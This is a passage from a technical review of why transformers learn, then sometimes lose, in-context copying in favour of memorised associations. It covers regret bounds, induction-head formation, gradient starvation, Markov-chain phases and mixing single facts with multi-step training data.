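The copier is clearly better after ten observations, and the table is clearly better after 10,000. At 1,000, the bound is inconclusive, but the table is already better by the direct calculation. The two columns differ because $\ln N_x/N_x$ is the rate for the average loss over all $N_x$ predictions made while learning, including the poor early ones. The table overtakes the copier somewhere between 180 and 1,900 observations by the bound, and between about 30 and 215 on the next prediction alone.

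When the prompt is less helpful, the table needs fewer observations to do better than the copier. If seven of the eight labels are irrelevant, the copier's loss is at least 0.49, and ten observations are enough for the table to reach a lower loss.

The copier's floor depends on the limit on $A$. With $B=1$ and inputs of length at most 1, the closest input can receive at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of the furthest. Raising $B$ to 25 would cut the irrelevant label's contribution to the lower bound from 0.019 to less than 0.00001. The remaining 0.009 of the bound comes from $\epsilon$. In Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model, attention can become as sharp as needed, so irrelevant labels impose no permanent floor. The case for a crossover is therefore strong where something keeps copying imperfect, such as soft attention, noisy inputs or prompts without the right label, and much weaker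 where copying can be exact.

### From test error to training loss

The ideal gate compares errors on new data, which a model cannot observe during training. Chan and colleagues instead use regret, a standard quantity in online learning theory. Regret is a learner's total loss over a sequence of examples minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor chosen in hindsight. A learner has "no regret" if its average regret per example goes to zero as the number of examples grows.

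The algorithm handles one example at a time. It predicts, measures the table's loss and the copier's loss, and updates each with its own loss. The gate then moves towards whichever had the lower loss on that example. Because the algorithm scores each example before learning from it, each one serves as a small test on new data.

The total regret is at most the sum of three others:

$$\sum_{t}\ell(f_t)-\sum_{t}\ell(f^*)\;\le\; R_\alpha+R_g+R_h .$$

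$R_\alpha$ is the regret of learning the gate. $R_g$ is the table's regret on only the examples where the best table beats the best copier, and $R_h$ is the copier's regret on the rest. If all three grow slowly, the combined model eventually does about as well as the best choice for every input. Simple gradient methods keep regret growing slowly for the gate and the table, because the gate's loss is linear in $\alpha$ and the table's loss is convex.

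The guarantee for the gate is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ after $T$ examples with $K$ distinct prompts, or $\sqrt{K/T}$ per example. With 1,000 distinct prompts and a million examples, the per-example bound is about 0.03, before constants. But if almost every prompt is new, as in ordinary text, $K$ is close to $T$ and the bound is uninformative. A useful gate would then have to generalise from one prompt to another, and Chan and colleagues note that continuous inputs need extra assumptions of this kind.

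### Why gradient descent on a transformer is different

The regret argument also assumes that the model succeeds in learning to copy. The result in the main text omits the regret from learning $h$, and the three-term version in the appendix includes it as $R_h$ but does not show that gradient descent keeps it small. The loss is not generally convex in attention weights. In Nguyen and Reddy's network, copying appears only after a long delay that depends on the initial weights, and it never appears on some data.

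The separate losses are a further departure. A transformer receives one loss, for its combined output, and this changes what each part learns. Gibson and colleagues describe the effect with a gate of the same form in their work on two-layer transformers. Let $p_g$ and $p_h$ be the probabilities that the two parts give to the correct answer, so that the loss is $-\ln p$ with

$$p=\alpha p_g+(1-\alpha)p_h,\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}=\frac{p_g-p_h}{p},\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_g}=\frac{\alpha}{p} .$$

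The gate still moves towards the better part, but the table's gradient is now multiplied by $\alpha$, so the part that is behind also learns more slowly. Suppose copying gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the table gives it 0.1, and the gate puts 1 per cent of its weight on the table. If the table were trained on its own loss, the gradient with respect to its probability would be 10. With the combined loss, it is 0.011, about 900 times smaller.

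If the gate adapts faster than the two parts, a small early lead can therefore determine which part the model ends up relying on, even if the other would eventually have been more accurate. In the regret argument, by contrast, the table keeps learning at full speed while the model relies on copying, so it always has a chance to overtake copying. The regret argument is useful for identifying which strategy a model should eventually prefer for an input, but it does not show when a transformer will switch, or that it will switch at all.

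### Common classes from memory, rare ones from the prompt

In their synthetic experiments, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. The data had five common and five rare classes, and 90 per cent of the queries came from the common ones. Each class had a fixed direction in 64 dimensions, and its inputs were noisy copies of that direction, rescaled to length 1. In the main experiment, each prompt contained one labelled input, which belonged to the query's class 90 per cent of the time.

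Each common class supplies 18 per cent of the queries and each rare one 2 per cent. If the table needs, say, 200 observations of a class to outperform the copier, it reaches that point after about 1,100 examples for a common class and 10,000 for a rare one. Between those points, the best strategy is to use memory for the common classes and the prompt for the rare ones. With more data, the rare classes also pass 200 observations, even though their share of the data has not changed, and the prompt loses its advantage.

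Like Reddy, the researchers changed the labels of known classes to see whether the network copied, this time shifting the labels within each group. They also trained two reference networks, one only on relevant prompts and the other only on irrelevant ones, to estimate how well each strategy could do.

As the training set grew from 64 to about a million examples, the network first copied from the prompt and then stopped, and it stopped at a smaller training set size for common classes than for rare ones. Between those two sizes, it used memory for common classes and the prompt for rare ones. Musat and colleagues find a similar division in their attention-only model.

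Several variations also went as the theory predicts:

- With 95 rare classes instead of five, copying took more data to appear but also lasted to larger training sets. In a series with up to 495 rare classes, the network stopped copying for the rare ones at about the point where the memory-only reference network became the more accurate of the two.
- When the noise in the inputs was doubled, copying did not fade at any size tested.
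- In prompts with four labelled inputs, copying was weaker when fewer of them were relevant, and with only one relevant input it never appeared.

The result with extra noise depends on the short prompt. At the higher noise level, the noise is about three times as long as the class direction, and two inputs of the same class have an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. This makes classes hard to memorise. It would also make inputs hard to match, but when the prompt has only one labelled input, the network can copy its label without comparing anything. With several labelled inputs to choose from, noise should hurt both memorising and matching.

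With one relevant input in four, even the reference network trained only on relevant prompts relied on memory. The ideal copier exists in this setting, but gradient descent did not find it. The regret argument does not account for this failure, which is a reason to be cautious about the theory.

The horizontal axis in these experiments is also the size of the training set, and every network trained for 50,000 steps of 32 examples. A network with 1,024 training examples therefore saw each one about 1,560 times. After the first pass, predicting an example no longer tests the network on new data, so these runs do not follow the sequential procedure in the regret argument. They still support the simpler claim that networks tend to learn the more accurate strategy.

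The pattern does not require attention, since a gated recurrent unit, a type of recurrent network, followed the same general trend. The recurrent networks tested in 2022 stayed at chance, but they had to find the right label among eight pairs, while the gated recurrent unit had only one label to copy.

### The same test on handwritten characters

Chan and colleagues made 20 Omniglot character classes common and the other 1,603 rare, with two labelled images in each prompt. A common class was about 720 times as frequent as a rare one. Each rare class came up as the query about 200 times over 100,000 training steps, while a common class came up more often than that within the first 200 steps.

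The network never copied for the common classes. It copied for the rare ones at first, but this gradually stopped with more training and with larger training sets. The theory predicts this, and here the researchers did measure the change over training time as well. The network also copied when shown drawings it had not seen before, so copying did not depend on recognising particular images.

One Omniglot result contradicts the account. With heavy noise in the images, the memory-only reference network never became more accurate than the copying one, yet the main network still lost its ability to copy as the training set grew. Chan and colleagues call this their most surprising case and do not explain it. The reference networks only approximate what the two strategies can achieve, so memorization may be more accurate than the memory-only network was. Factors other than accuracy may also affect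 which strategy a transformer uses.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) returns to the original 2022 design and reports the same early rise in copying and gradual decline as memory improved. Networks that gained layers during training, or that applied the same layers repeatedly, relied more on the prompt than an ordinary network of equal effective depth. Repeating layers could weaken in-weights learning. So the balance between the strategies depends on architecture as well as on how often each class occurs.

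### When copying persists

If the theory is right, copying should last wherever memory never becomes more accurate, and whether it does can depend on label noise. Suppose an input has its usual label with probability $1-p$ and the opposite one with probability $p$. A memorized table that always gives the usual label is wrong with probability $p$. If the noise in the prompt is independent of the noise in the answer, copying is wrong when exactly one of the two labels is flipped, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p=0.1$, memory is wrong 10 per cent of the time and copying 18 per cent, so memory should replace copying. But if the two labels are always flipped together, copying makes no errors and memory is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, so copying should persist.

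A task that both strategies can solve perfectly is a harder case for the theory. The 2023 experiments that first documented transience used such tasks. Chan and colleagues trained on ten million examples without input noise, and every prompt contained the query's class. On the synthetic task, with one labelled input, copying had not faded after millions of steps. On Omniglot, with two labelled inputs, it weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared.

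They suggest that copying may be slightly worse than memory on Omniglot, where the network must pick the correct one of two images, and no worse on the synthetic task. That is plausible, but they could not measure the accuracy of pure copying, because even a network trained only on relevant prompts may use its memory. Without that measurement, the theory fits either outcome. Nguyen and Reddy's account of regularisation does make a definite prediction, that exact copying fades if a penalty is applied to attention and otherwise persists.

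Ordinary language data probably favour memory for many inputs. At the start of a document, a model has no useful context and must predict from its weights, and the associations it learns remain available later in the text. Chan and colleagues add that if a gate varies smoothly between similar inputs, a preference for memory would extend to nearby inputs where copying works equally well.

### Memorised cities in Gemini Nano 1

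Chan and colleagues tested whether memorising can displace copying in a real language model by fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. Four used real names and cities, such as Kaitlyn and Kingston, and four used invented strings. Before fine-tuning, none of the model's answers matched the training data. Afterwards, it gave all four real cities and two of the four invented ones.

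The researchers then put a contradictory statement before each question, for example that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an invented city. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times. Twice it gave the memorised answer instead, and for Kaitlyn it assigned a probability of 89 per cent to "Kingston" and 8 per cent to "Kjheergg". The other two times it produced "Kxxh" and "Kjee", which matched neither the memorised city nor the one in the prompt.

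The probability of the memorised answer rose in all eight cases, though it often stayed negligible. For Liz, "London" became about 600 times as likely, but its probability was still only about one in 90 million. With longer prompts, the probability of the memorised answer no longer rose consistently. When the contradictory city was Toronto, the fine-tuned model almost always followed the prompt.

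This small experiment shows that new memories can override the prompt, but it does not test the theory of rare and common inputs, because the researchers did not vary how often each fact occurred. They also did not compare the model with one fine-tuned on unrelated facts. The two garbled answers suggest that fine-tuning damaged the copying of unfamiliar strings in general, which would also explain why a familiar city was easier to follow.

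### Fit against complexity

Chan and colleagues compare the strategies only by their error. Wurgaft and colleagues use a trade-off between fit and simplicity to derive a formula for how far a network has moved from generalising to memorising. They treat the two predictors as rival hypotheses about the training data. In Bayesian statistics, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the hypotheses assign to the data. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

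After $t$ training steps on $K$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta(t,K)=\gamma\,t^{\,1-a}\,\Delta L(K)-\ln 2\,\big(S_M^{\beta}-S_G^{\beta}\big),$$

and the network's prediction is an average of the two predictors, with weight $\sigma(\eta)$ on the memorising one. $\Delta L$ is the amount by which the memorising predictor's loss on the training tasks is lower. $S_M$ and $S_G$ measure complexity as the size in bits of each predictor's compressed code and data. Only $S_M$ grows with $K$. The three constants $a$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

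The power $1-a$ reflects an assumption that networks use data less efficiently than an ideal Bayesian would, with their loss falling as $t^{-a}$. The network changes from generalising to memorising when the two terms balance, at

$$t^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(S_M^{\beta}-S_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L(K)}\right]^{\frac1{1-a}} .$$

If $a$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would make the network generalise for four times as long. More tasks also bring the two predictors closer together, which reduces $\Delta L$ and extends this period further.

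Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task, using 72 combinations of task, prompt length, dimension and network width, with 11 training runs for each. They fitted the formula's three constants on 80 per cent of the combinations of training time and task diversity and held back the rest. For regression, the formula explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' outputs. Dropping any of the constants made the fit worse.

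The formula also predicts that the weight on memorising follows an S-shaped curve in $t^{1-a}$, and that behaviour changes quickly near the boundary between the strategies. Both predictions held in the urn task. The time to transience grew faster than linearly, which also fitted the formula except in the two longest runs, with 256 and 512 urns, where the networks took longer to memorise than predicted.

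Other deviations were more serious. At a constant learning rate, some networks stopped short of full memorisation, although the formula predicts they should reach it. Lowering the learning rate during training helped, but in linear regression it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. For labelling in 16 dimensions with few items, the complexity measure favoured the wrong predictor, and the researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's code size by five to correct this. They also left out the start of training, before the network resembles a mixture of the two predictors. The account summarises the middle of training well, but its complexity measure is its weakest part.

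The formula's main limitation for rare and common inputs is that it uses one weight, $\sigma(\eta)$, for the whole network. All tasks in these experiments are equally common. A network that recalls common classes while copying the labels of rare ones needs a different weight for each kind of input, which Chan and colleagues' gate allows.

The two-layer experiments of Gibson and colleagues leave open whether networks trained on very diverse data ever memorise. Under the Bayesian formula, every network eventually memorises if $\Delta L$ is above zero. In their Markov-chain task, the duration of generalisation grew with the number of chains, $K$, as $(K_2^*-K)^{-2}$, where the capacity threshold $K_2^*$ is about 7,000 chains. By that rule, generalisation lasts 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000, and above about 7,000 it never ends. But they estimated the threshold from runs of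 finite length, which cannot distinguish a network that never memorises from one that takes extremely long to do so.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether the two predictors are rivals. They show that in linear regression the generalising solution is approximately the memorising one without its more complicated terms. They study kernel regression, which has fixed features and can be analysed exactly. As the data grow, kernel regression first learns the average task, then a simple rule that works for any task, and finally the details of the particular training tasks. Generalisation is then a stage of underfitting before memorisation, and the theory predicts its transience without fitting any constants to training curves.

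In their most informative test, the researchers trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks each. Some sets of tasks were drawn unaltered from a bell curve. In others, the researchers removed the kurtosis, a measure of one kind of departure from a bell curve. Networks trained on the unaltered sets went on to memorise, while those trained without kurtosis generalised throughout. With about a third of the kurtosis left, memorising began later than usual. Storing 256 tasks takes a similar number of bits in each case, so a complexity penalty based on storage size does not readily explain the difference.

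Turnbull and Simon analyze only regression with Gaussian inputs. In the middle stage, their models learn a simple rule that sums the prompt's answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the query. Copying the label of a matching item is nearly the same computation, so the underfitting account might extend to labelling tasks, but they did not test it there.

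## Whether the order holds in two-layer models

One-layer theory builds the link between a token and its predecessor into the model. A two-layer transformer has to learn this link, so stored associations should have a larger head start. In experiments, two-layer transformers do learn stored associations first when the data contain a few stable ones that are easy to store. When there are thousands of items to memorise, or when the last token has no usual successor, they learn to use the prompt first.

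### The last layer learns first

*Birth of a Transformer* documented the order in 2023, before the one-layer theorems. Bietti and colleagues generated sequences of 256 characters from the letter-pair frequencies of a small Shakespeare text, but changed the rule for a few trigger characters. For each sequence, they randomly drew one successor for each trigger, and it followed that trigger every time. A model could store the ordinary pairs in its weights but had to find the triggers' successors in the prompt.

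From a trigger's second occurrence onwards, a two-layer transformer predicted the successor with over 99 per cent accuracy if the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 per cent if they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55 per cent.

To follow the matrices separately, Bietti and colleagues froze some of them at random values and added one linear feed-forward layer at the end. That layer learned the ordinary pairs early in training, well before the network could recall the triggers' successors. This supports the one-step result for the noisy recall task, where the feed-forward layer also learns first because it receives the last token without other tokens mixed in. But the ordinary pair frequencies never determine what follows a trigger when the triggers are fixed, so learning them does not reduce the error on the triggers' successors. The experiment shows that the network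 learns the pairs before it learns recall, but not that learning one delays the other. Recall took longer to develop with fewer triggers, with rare ones, and with triggers that changed between sequences.

Within the induction head, the matrices closest to the output were learned first. When Bietti and colleagues froze different parts for the first 300 iterations, the second attention layer's output matrix could learn from a plain average of the prompt, but the attention scores learned nothing until that matrix had. The second layer's scores were then easier to learn before the first layer's than after them. The researchers also proved that three gradient steps on these matrices can produce an induction head, but the theorem imposes this order by training one matrix per step.

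Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved the order for parts that train together. Their prompts contain $N$ items, each followed by its label, and every prompt uses new random vectors, so there is nothing to memorise. They reduce the induction head to three strengths that start at zero:

- $\alpha$ makes the first layer attend from each label to the item before it.
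- $\beta$ makes the second layer attend to the label whose item matches the query.
- $\gamma$ makes the output matrix copy what the second layer retrieves.

Writing $T$ for the time at which a strength reaches one half, they prove that

$$T_\gamma<T_\beta<T_\alpha,\qquad T_\gamma\propto N,\qquad T_\beta,\,T_\alpha\propto N^2 .$$

Untrained attention averages the prompt, so the correct label makes up only about $1/N$ of the output, and the gradient for $\gamma$ is of order $1/N$. The gradient for $\beta$ is of order $1/N^2$ because it also depends on the average in the untrained first layer, where the item's contribution at the label's position is of order $1/N$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have been learned, $\alpha$ has a strong gradient and is learned quickly.

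One-layer theory leaves out the second average, and in Nguyen and Reddy's model the time to learn copying grows only in proportion to the prompt length $N$. If that time grew as $N^2$, and copying still competed with memorising as it does in their model, doubling $N$ would raise the threshold number of items about sevenfold instead of 2.7-fold.

The growth is not always quadratic, though. Nguyen and Reddy measured growth proportional to $N$ in a two-layer transformer. Gibson and colleagues derived growth of order $N/\log N$ for sequences of ten recurring states, and confirmed it in a two-layer transformer without its first feed-forward layer. A likely reason is that a longer sequence of recurring states contains more useful matches, whereas Muşat and colleagues allow only one match per prompt. How much one-layer theory understates the delay therefore depends on how often the relevant token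 recurs.

### A space of 28 directions

In a 2026 follow-up, Musat and colleagues added token pairs that the model can memorise. Common tokens come in fixed pairs, while rare tokens have no usual partner. A prompt lists several pairs and ends with a single token, and the model must name its partner. Copying the partner from the prompt works for every token, but memorised pairs help only with common ones. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layer.

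Their main theorem shows that training stays within a small set of weights. Swapping two common pairs throughout the training data leaves the data's distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must keep the same form. A matrix consistent with every such swap can only leave a common token as it is or turn it into its partner. Random gaps between the pairs similarly restrict positions, so a matrix can match a position only with itself or with the one before it.

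These four elementary maps give the first layer's attention scores four possible directions. In the second layer, the query and the key can each use either the original input or what the first layer retrieved, which makes $2\times2\times4=16$ directions. The output matrix can read from four sources and return either the token it finds or that token's partner, which adds eight. The total is 28 directions, compared with about 50,000 weights in the trained model.

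If the weights start in this space, gradient descent on the average loss never leaves it. Musat and colleagues saw weights from a random start become increasingly aligned with the space during training, but did not prove that they will move into it. The proof assumes orthogonal embeddings and fixed value matrices that write into separate subspaces, and it treats each query-key product as one matrix. Extending the proof to feed-forward layers requires those layers to have a matching structure, and Musat and colleagues only sketch how to extend it to trainable value matrices.

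Only four of the 28 directions grew appreciably in the experiment. Three were the $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ of the induction head. The fourth, $\delta$, maps the last token directly to its stored partner in the output matrix and takes the place of a feed-forward layer.

The stored pairs are equally common and interchangeable, so a single number can represent them all. This simplifies the theory, but it also means the model cannot memorise frequent pairs before less frequent ones, an order that is central to Chan and colleagues' account of rare and common inputs.

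### How stored pairs reduce the gradient for copying

The model's logits are the sum of a copying part, which depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and a stored part, which adds $\delta$ to the usual partner of the last token. For any of the three copying strengths, written $\theta$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_k\big(p_k-\mathbb 1\{y=k\}\big)\frac{\partial z^{\text{copy}}_k}{\partial\theta}.$$

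The last factor does not contain $\delta$, so stored pairs affect copying only through the probabilities $p_k$. When the stored partner is the correct answer, the error in brackets shrinks to order $Ve^{-\delta}$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, so the induction head learns almost nothing from that prompt. The error remains when the last token is rare or when the prompt pairs a common token with a different partner.

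Let $f_r$ be the fraction of queries that are rare and $f_v$ the fraction of common queries with a changed partner. Once $\delta$ is large,

$$\nabla_{\text{copy}}L\;\approx\;\big(f_r+(1-f_r)f_v\big)\,\nabla_{\text{copy}}L\big|_{\delta=0}.$$

This loss of training signal is often called gradient starvation. It supports Nguyen and Reddy's claim that, in one-layer models, memorising slows the learning of attention by removing the error that attention learns from. Their network can eventually memorise every item, which removes nearly all the error, whereas here rare tokens and changed partners always leave some error.

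| Rare queries | Common queries with a changed partner | Copying gradient that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 28% |

The last row probably overstates the starvation. If a fifth of common queries have a changed partner, the best stored prediction gives the usual partner a probability of only 80 per cent, so gradient descent should not make $\delta$ very large. Some error then remains even when the usual partner is correct, and including it raises the 28 per cent to about 42 per cent.

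Repeating the relevant pair has the opposite effect. If it appears $b$ times among many other pairs, the copying gradient is about $b$ times as large, which supports the idea that having several matches in a prompt is like having a shorter prompt. The proof holds only when $b$ is small compared with the number of pairs, so it does not strictly cover the 2022 experiments, where three of the eight pairs matched.

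In the main experiment, Musat and colleagues used 16 common and 64 rare tokens and drew rare ones with probability 0.9. Each prompt had four pairs and a query, and training lasted 250 steps of 256 prompts each. The model learned the stored pairs first, before $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ had changed much, and then formed the induction head. One-layer theory predicts this order for simple associations, but the experiment used only one random seed.

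However, the run is a weak test of starvation because it corresponds to the first row of the table, where stored pairs remove only a tenth of the copying gradient and should delay the induction head by roughly 11 per cent.

After training, the researchers deleted everything except chosen directions:

| Directions kept | Training loss | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
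| Whole model | 1.41 | 77% | 22% |
| $\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta$ | 1.06 | 76% | 14% |
| $\alpha,\beta,\gamma$ | 1.03 | 75% | 10% |
| $\delta$ | 4.34 | 1% | 99% |

When any one of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ was missing, in-context accuracy fell to 5 per cent or less, so these three directions do form the induction head. The whole model scored only 22 per cent on the in-weights test, but with $\delta$ alone it scored 99 per cent. The pairs were still in the weights, but the induction head was overriding them with tokens from prompts that did not contain the answer. The in-weights score can therefore fall without any forgetting.

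The losses also show that the run did not meet the conditions of the starvation theorem. Guessing uniformly among 80 tokens gives a loss of 4.38. A very large $\delta$ that made the prediction correct for every common query and had no effect on rare ones would reduce this to about 3.94, but the loss with $\delta$ alone was 4.34. Either the stored logit was still fairly small, or it disturbed predictions after rare tokens. The formula is a plausible guide to which data favour copying, but it still needs a quantitative test.

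### Strategies that share parts

In this model, $\delta$ and the induction head affect each other only through the output probabilities. Singh and colleagues found a closer connection in the network that ended up using a hybrid strategy of finding the query's stored label in the prompt and copying it.

The 28 directions allow this hybrid, because the second layer can attend to the query's stored partner and $\gamma$ can copy that partner to the output, as it does for the induction head. The required attention direction did not grow noticeably in Musat and colleagues' experiment, probably because nine out of ten queries had no stored partner.

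Singh and colleagues trained a network with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no feed-forward layers. The data had 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, and each prompt contained two labelled drawings and a query from one of their classes. In-context learning appeared first and coexisted with the hybrid from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, after which the hybrid dominated.

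This reverses the order in the experiments with letter pairs and common tokens, probably because there was much more to memorise. Musat and colleagues' network had to store only eight common pairs. When Singh and colleagues reduced the data to 1,600 classes with five drawings each, in-context learning did not emerge. This dependence on the number of classes supports the one-layer theory of a race.

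Other results contradict that theory. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, memorising can only slow copying down, so a network that cannot memorise should learn to copy sooner. Singh and colleagues tested this by changing the labels in every prompt, which made copying the only useful strategy. The network plateaued and learned much more slowly than on ordinary data. When they gave it the final second-layer weights from an ordinary run, in which the hybrid had already taken over, it learned to copy quickly.

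The earlier period of copying might still have shaped those weights. The researchers therefore repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on data for the hybrid strategy. Second-layer weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences made copying learnable, but earlier and later ones did not. Learning the hybrid can thus build a part that copying needs, until that part becomes too specialised. A network that had fully learned the hybrid from this data did not learn to copy, even when the researchers switched it to the ordinary data.

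Singh and colleagues summarise the interaction in a small model with four vectors:

$$L=\big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\kappa\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

The product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so each strategy works only if all three of its vectors match their targets, which are starred. Copying uses $a$, the hybrid uses $d$, and both use $b$ and $c$, which represent the shared second layer. The last term penalizes keeping both $a$ and $d$, to represent two strategies that need the first layer for different things. The hybrid is slower to learn because $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has only 20.

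The constant $\mu$ stands for the error that copying leaves. Copying appears first with both $\mu=0.1$ and $\mu=0$. It then gives way to the hybrid when $\mu=0.1$, but persists when $\mu=0$.

The researchers designed the model to reproduce what they had already seen, so the case of $\mu=0$ is the better test. The prompt then contains an exact copy of the queried drawing, so copying can be free of error. In-context learning persisted in the two-layer network in this case. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, although the comparison run on ordinary data had not fully lost the ability there either. This supports Chan and colleagues' claim that copying should last when memory is no more accurate than copying.

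In the small network, in-context learning emerged with learned position embeddings but not with two other common position encodings. With feed-forward layers and five drawings per class, it faded and later returned, so it is hard to say which strategy the network would end up using.

Different copying circuits can also help or hinder one another. In a three-layer network, Musat and colleagues identified three possible induction heads, one for each pair of layers. They varied two initial strengths over several thousand runs and recorded which head won. The head in layers 1 and 2 seemed to win only when its own matching component and that of the head in layers 2 and 3 both started strong. They suggest that the latter component held back the head in layers 1 and 3. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, a larger initial attention strength always favours copying, but when there are several circuits, making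 one stronger at the start can help another.

### Four phases on Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues studied a task in which memorising also requires the prompt. They drew $K$ Markov chains over ten states before training. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. Each prompt is a sequence from one of the $K$ chains, and a two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers has to predict the next state. It can do so in four ways:

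| | Using how often each state occurs | Using which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict states in proportion to their frequency in the prompt | Predict what has followed the current state in the prompt |
| Memorising | Identify the chain from the frequencies and recall its table | Identify the chain from successive pairs and recall its table |

For nearly every $K$, the network first predicts states by their frequency in the prompt. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then starts memorising, at first from frequencies and gradually from pairs. With more chains, it switches abruptly to the strategy in the upper right, which needs an induction head. If there are between about 94 and 7,000 chains, memorising eventually replaces the induction head.

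The first strategy learned is a crude form of in-context learning, so associations stored in the weights do not always come first. This is probably because, averaged over many random chains, each state is about equally likely to follow any other, so the last token alone barely helps predict the next. Chen and colleagues' one-step theorem concerns a token that often follows the trigger in every prompt. These data contain no such token, so the result limits the theorem's scope without contradicting it.

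The memorising phases also use both the weights and the prompt. In the later phase, the first attention and feed-forward layers encode each pair of successive states, and the second attention layer averages these codes. The last feed-forward layer uses the average to select a stored table. When the researchers replaced the average with one from a different chain, the network predicted according to that chain's table. Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer theory has no counterpart to this strategy, because its memorising part uses only the query.

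The boundary at 94 chains strongly supports the idea of a race. Near it, 64 runs that differed only in their initial weights either formed an induction head fairly early or never formed one. Gibson and colleagues then slowed the learning of previous-token attention without changing the architecture, and the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the last feed-forward layer the identity of the chain that had produced the prompt, the boundary rose about tenfold. The boundary is far below the 10,000 items of Nguyen and Reddy's task, but each chain has 90 independent probabilities to store, while each item has one binary label.

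Weak hints in the data also help the induction head to form, as they do in the one-layer model. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again denoting previous-token attention and matching, the equations near the start are

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N .$$

$F$ is about 0.08 and reflects a slight tendency of the chains to return to the state they were in two steps earlier. $I$ is positive because the current state is slightly over-represented in the text before its usual successors. Neither effect helps prediction much, but together they push both strengths in the right direction. Without them, the loss would at first depend only on the product $\alpha\beta$, so two negative strengths would do as well as two positive ones. Balanced labels create a similar problem in Nguyen and Reddy's task.

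To test the equations, Gibson and colleagues resampled the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the hint for $\alpha$. As predicted, $\alpha$ then grew as $t^2$ instead of $t$, while $\beta$ still grew as $t$. In the unmodified task, $\beta$ grows faster than $\alpha$, which agrees with the finding that later layers learn first.

Capacity appears to set the upper boundary. The share of chains that the network memorises falls as $K$ grows and extrapolates to zero at a $K$ of about 5,000, close to the estimate of 7,000 from the timing of the switch. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs hardly changed the boundary, but removing a layer from the part that retrieves the tables lowered it tenfold. Speed therefore determines whether an induction head forms before the network memorises, while capacity determines whether memorising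 can later replace the induction head.

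## Mixing single facts with multi-step examples

When Gibson and colleagues' network memorises Markov chains, it identifies the chain from the prompt and retrieves that chain's transition table from its weights. Many ordinary questions need a similar combination. To name the trainer of Ann's assessor, for example, a model can get the order of the steps from the question, but its weights must already store who Ann's assessor is and who trained that assessor.

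In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask how to divide a fixed training budget for such tasks between single facts and worked examples that chain several facts together, when the worked examples use only some of the facts. The best mixture is the one that best prepares a model to use a stored fact at a step where it has never practised using that fact. It is not a threshold between memorising and copying, because the prompt and the weights are not competing sources of the answer here.

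### The state-tracking task

The task has $N$ entities and $M$ relations. Each relation $r$ is a fixed permutation $\pi_r$, which sends every entity to one entity and never sends two to the same place. The table of outcomes therefore has $D=NM$ entries, or facts. A prompt lists $L$ relations and then a starting entity $e_0$, and the model has to name every state along the way:

$$e_\ell=\pi_{r_\ell}(e_{\ell-1}),\qquad \ell=1,\dots,L .$$

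The prompt contains the relations and their order but none of the outcomes, so the model needs in-weights learning for the table and in-context learning to choose the right relation at each step.

Before training, the researchers pick a random fraction $q$ of the facts and keep them out of all multi-step examples. The remaining fraction, $p=1-q$, is the coverage. Both kinds of training example use the same prompt format. Single-fact examples cover the whole table, and each trains only the first prediction, $e_1$. A multi-step example trains all $L$ predictions but uses only covered facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses a similar split for two-step questions, with every fact in training but only 95 per cent of them in two-step examples.

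The mixed loss is

$$L_\beta=\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{single}}\big[\ell_1\big]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb E_{\text{multi}}\Big[\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell_\ell\Big],$$

where $\ell_\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss on the $\ell$-th state when the model sees the true earlier states. The weight on single facts, $\beta$, runs from 0 (only multi-step examples) to 1 (only single facts). Because of the factor $1/L$, each step of a multi-step example counts for less as chains get longer.

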